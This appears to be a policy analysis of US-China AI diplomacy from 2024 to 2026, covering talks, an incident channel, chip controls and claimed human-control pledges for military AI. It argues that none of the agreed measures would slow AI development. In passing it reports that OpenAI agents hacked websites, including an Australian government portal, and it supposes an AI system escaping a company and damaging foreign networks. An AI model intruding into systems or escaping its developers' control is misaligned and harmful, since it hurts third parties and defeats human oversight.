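Between May 2024 and November 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI, to set up a way of warning each other about incidents, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. They did not agree to develop AI more slowly. An agreement is good evidence of a government's priorities only if the government has to give up something it values to keep it.

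### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Chinese and American officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. According to China Radio, as carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, they discussed technological risks, global governance and how AI could support economic and social progress. The Chinese side said it was ready to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards. It also objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

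China Radio reported no agreement from the meeting, and neither side gave anything up by attending. China's complaint about the restrictions is more informative, because Beijing and its state media have brought them up whenever Washington has proposed cooperating on safety. If the United States relaxed its chip controls in return for such cooperation, it would give up part of its lead.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy for both to accept, since a machine that could launch missiles on its own would take power from the leaders themselves. The statement covered only that decision, so an officer advising either president could still rely on AI to judge whether an attack was under way.

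### Two years without talks

The governments then held no official talks on AI until September 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds the gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents there had been. The gap began eight months before Biden left office, so Trump's return can't explain all of it.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opened with a promise of "strategic stability" between the two countries. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve, and one, the sociologist Junmin Wang, saw no major breakthroughs on technology. Fudan University was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped make the two countries' discussion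 of AI more pragmatic.

Arranging the talks took four months. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first on AI under Trump. Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, and that China wanted technical rather than political talks but had not yet decided which ministries to send. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) reported that about 40 officials, scholars and business people discussed cooperation on AI, among other subjects, at a semi-official meeting in Beijing in August.

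The first round of the AI dialogue took place in the United States shortly before Xi's visit. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported. China's commerce ministry said the round was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Putting AI under the trade talks helps because the officials already meet often, but it also allows either side to treat AI safety as something to exchange for lower tariffs. A finance minister and a vice-premier can't judge whether a test for dangerous AI abilities is any good, so the talks depend heavily on which experts they bring.

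### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account of the results, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's account as a list.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
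| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |
| Word for the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
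| Basis of the wider relationship | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | The same words |

The sentences on AI match so closely that officials probably negotiated them together, and each side then used its own name for the technology. The small difference over the date could matter, because "by November" allows an earlier meeting to count. The Korea Times took the White House to mean the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen.

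The Chinese list also includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it could help if an automated weapon caused a clash.

The leaders differed in tone when they spoke, which the written accounts did not show. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", AFP reported. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Afterwards he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out sharing, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News.

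Xi's demand that AI stay under human control doesn't conflict with Trump's refusal to slow down, because a country can try to control AI while developing it as fast as possible. Trump refused explicitly. Xi did not publicly ask America to slow down or offer to slow down himself, and he had no public offer to answer. The summit is therefore much better evidence of Trump's position on slowing down than of Xi's.

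*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three days after the summit, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should have the central role, Xinhua reported. Non-binding talks between the two governments are acceptable to both because they create no international regulator for Washington to fear and leave Beijing free to seek one at the UN.

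### What counts as an incident

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". He says it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House's account doesn't define an incident. Stan reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

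A recent case shows why the definition matters. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. If that happened again, Washington might decide it need not tell Beijing, because the victim was a third country. Chinese officials would still want to know whether the same agents could get into Chinese networks. To answer properly, the Americans might have to reveal what the agents could do, which is the sort of information Trump does not want to share.

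A useful warning can therefore reveal some of the sender's secrets, and the September agreement lets each government decide how much to disclose. But a warning also helps the sender. If an AI system escapes from an American company and damages Chinese computers, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. Both governments would want such a channel even if they intended to race as fast as they could.

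### Bessent's speech and the chip limits

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the Dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that another aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that Bessent warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

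If the two governments exchanged methods and used similar tests for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, each would find it easier to understand the other's warnings. But Bessent did not propose requiring companies to run the tests or hold back models that failed them. Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a much larger step, because a compulsory test can delay a release.

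China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, responded to the speech in an editorial on 12 November. It accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China, a complaint Chinese officials had already made in Geneva.

Four days later, in the same week that Trump was due to meet Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions. The new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An administration that badly wanted a deal on AI might have waited, so the timing suggests it cared more about keeping the American lead than about goodwill at the talks. Unlike anything in the agreements, the limits are meant to slow Chinese AI, and China did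 not consent to them.

### The understanding reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, both countries should prevent safety risks from AI and keep it under human control. That account did not mention limits on military systems. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, since a general commitment to human control could include weapons. But China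 has not publicly confirmed the understanding, so its military could ignore it without breaking a public commitment.

Bessent also described it in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is a much weaker rule. If a commander approved an operation in the morning and drones then found and attacked targets by themselves all afternoon, a human would have been involved in the launch but not in any decision to kill. The weaker rule would permit the kind of weapon that both publics rated lowest in the survey of military AI.

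TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard in any case, because a drone that waits for human approval can look the same from outside as one that doesn't.

A strict rule would require both militaries to give up capabilities they want. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to decide and act faster than an enemy. Waiting for a human would slow them down. Liao also warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in every decision but change few of them. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the United States also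 wants more autonomous systems and announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

When CNBC asked how the understanding fitted with winning the AI race, Bessent called them "two very different" matters. He said the United States had to stay ahead, and that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

Trump went a little further. Frudd reports that he announced "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails at all. Matching safety rules for American and Chinese companies would be the most important thing the two governments had agreed. But no text has appeared, and Trump said he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He could use that condition to reject almost any rule that investors disliked. In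 Shenzhen he had told the other leaders that America opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

### Whether the Dialogue met in November

United Daily News reported on 21 November that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the Dialogue for the 27th. Their staff had been discussing the agenda and participants online and in person. On 24 November Caixin still described the round as due that month.

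No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by 5 December, so whether it took place, who attended and what resulted are unconfirmed. The officials may have met without publicity, or the meeting may have been delayed. If they did meet on time, an exchange of views would have been enough to fulfil the September commitment.

### Which measures would slow the race

An agreement would slow the race if it made developers wait, train less powerful models or keep a finished model off the market. The table shows whether this is true of what the governments have agreed, and of some limits they could have agreed but didn't.

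| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What AI developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Affirmed by Biden and Xi in 2024 | Nothing |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September 2026 | Nothing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed; "incident" undefined | Perhaps report incidents to their government |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Nothing, unless tests become compulsory |
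| Human involvement in major military operations | Reported by Bessent; not in writing | Nothing, unless they build weapons |
| Compulsory tests before release | Not agreed | Wait for the results, and hold back models that fail |
| Limits on training | Not agreed | Train smaller models, or wait longer between them |
| Joint pause | Not agreed | Stop developing more advanced models |

OpenAI, DeepSeek and their competitors could keep every commitment in the first five rows and still train their next models as soon as they had the chips. A strict rule on military AI could delay some weapons, but not the general models they are built on. The two governments have not agreed on any measure that would slow developers down, and neither seems to have formally proposed one to the other.

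The agreed measures still have value. A hotline or a rule that keeps humans in charge of missiles can prevent a war without delaying AI development. These measures address misunderstanding and military escalation, which both governments have reason to fear whoever is ahead in AI. They do much less about rushed development, or about a company losing control of a system it built too quickly.

### A first step or a substitute

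Supporters of the talks see them as a beginning. Xiao argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on crisis management and contacts between working officials suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship.

The case for this view is that any limit on training would first require the two governments to agree on what to measure, know whom to call about a suspected violation, and have some experience of getting honest answers. The Dialogue and the incident channel could provide all of this. In the stag hunt described earlier, a few years of reliable warnings might also convince each side that the other would hold back if asked.

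The less hopeful view is that the talks replace restraint. Leaders can tell worried voters or foreign governments that they are dealing with the danger, while their companies carry on as before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how this could happen even if both leaders are sincere. It argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further action, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". The problem is worse in the United States, where many senior officials change with each administration.

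The record so far better supports the less hopeful view. Geneva was also meant to be a first step, and the next came more than two years later. Progress has been faster in 2026, with the leaders meeting three times and widening the subject from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. But this progress has been on subjects where agreement requires them to give up little, and Bessent has publicly promised that the race will continue.

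A warning that embarrassed the government that sent it, or a shared test that delayed a model in both countries, would be better evidence of a first step. Trump and Xi had planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least agree on what counts as an incident.
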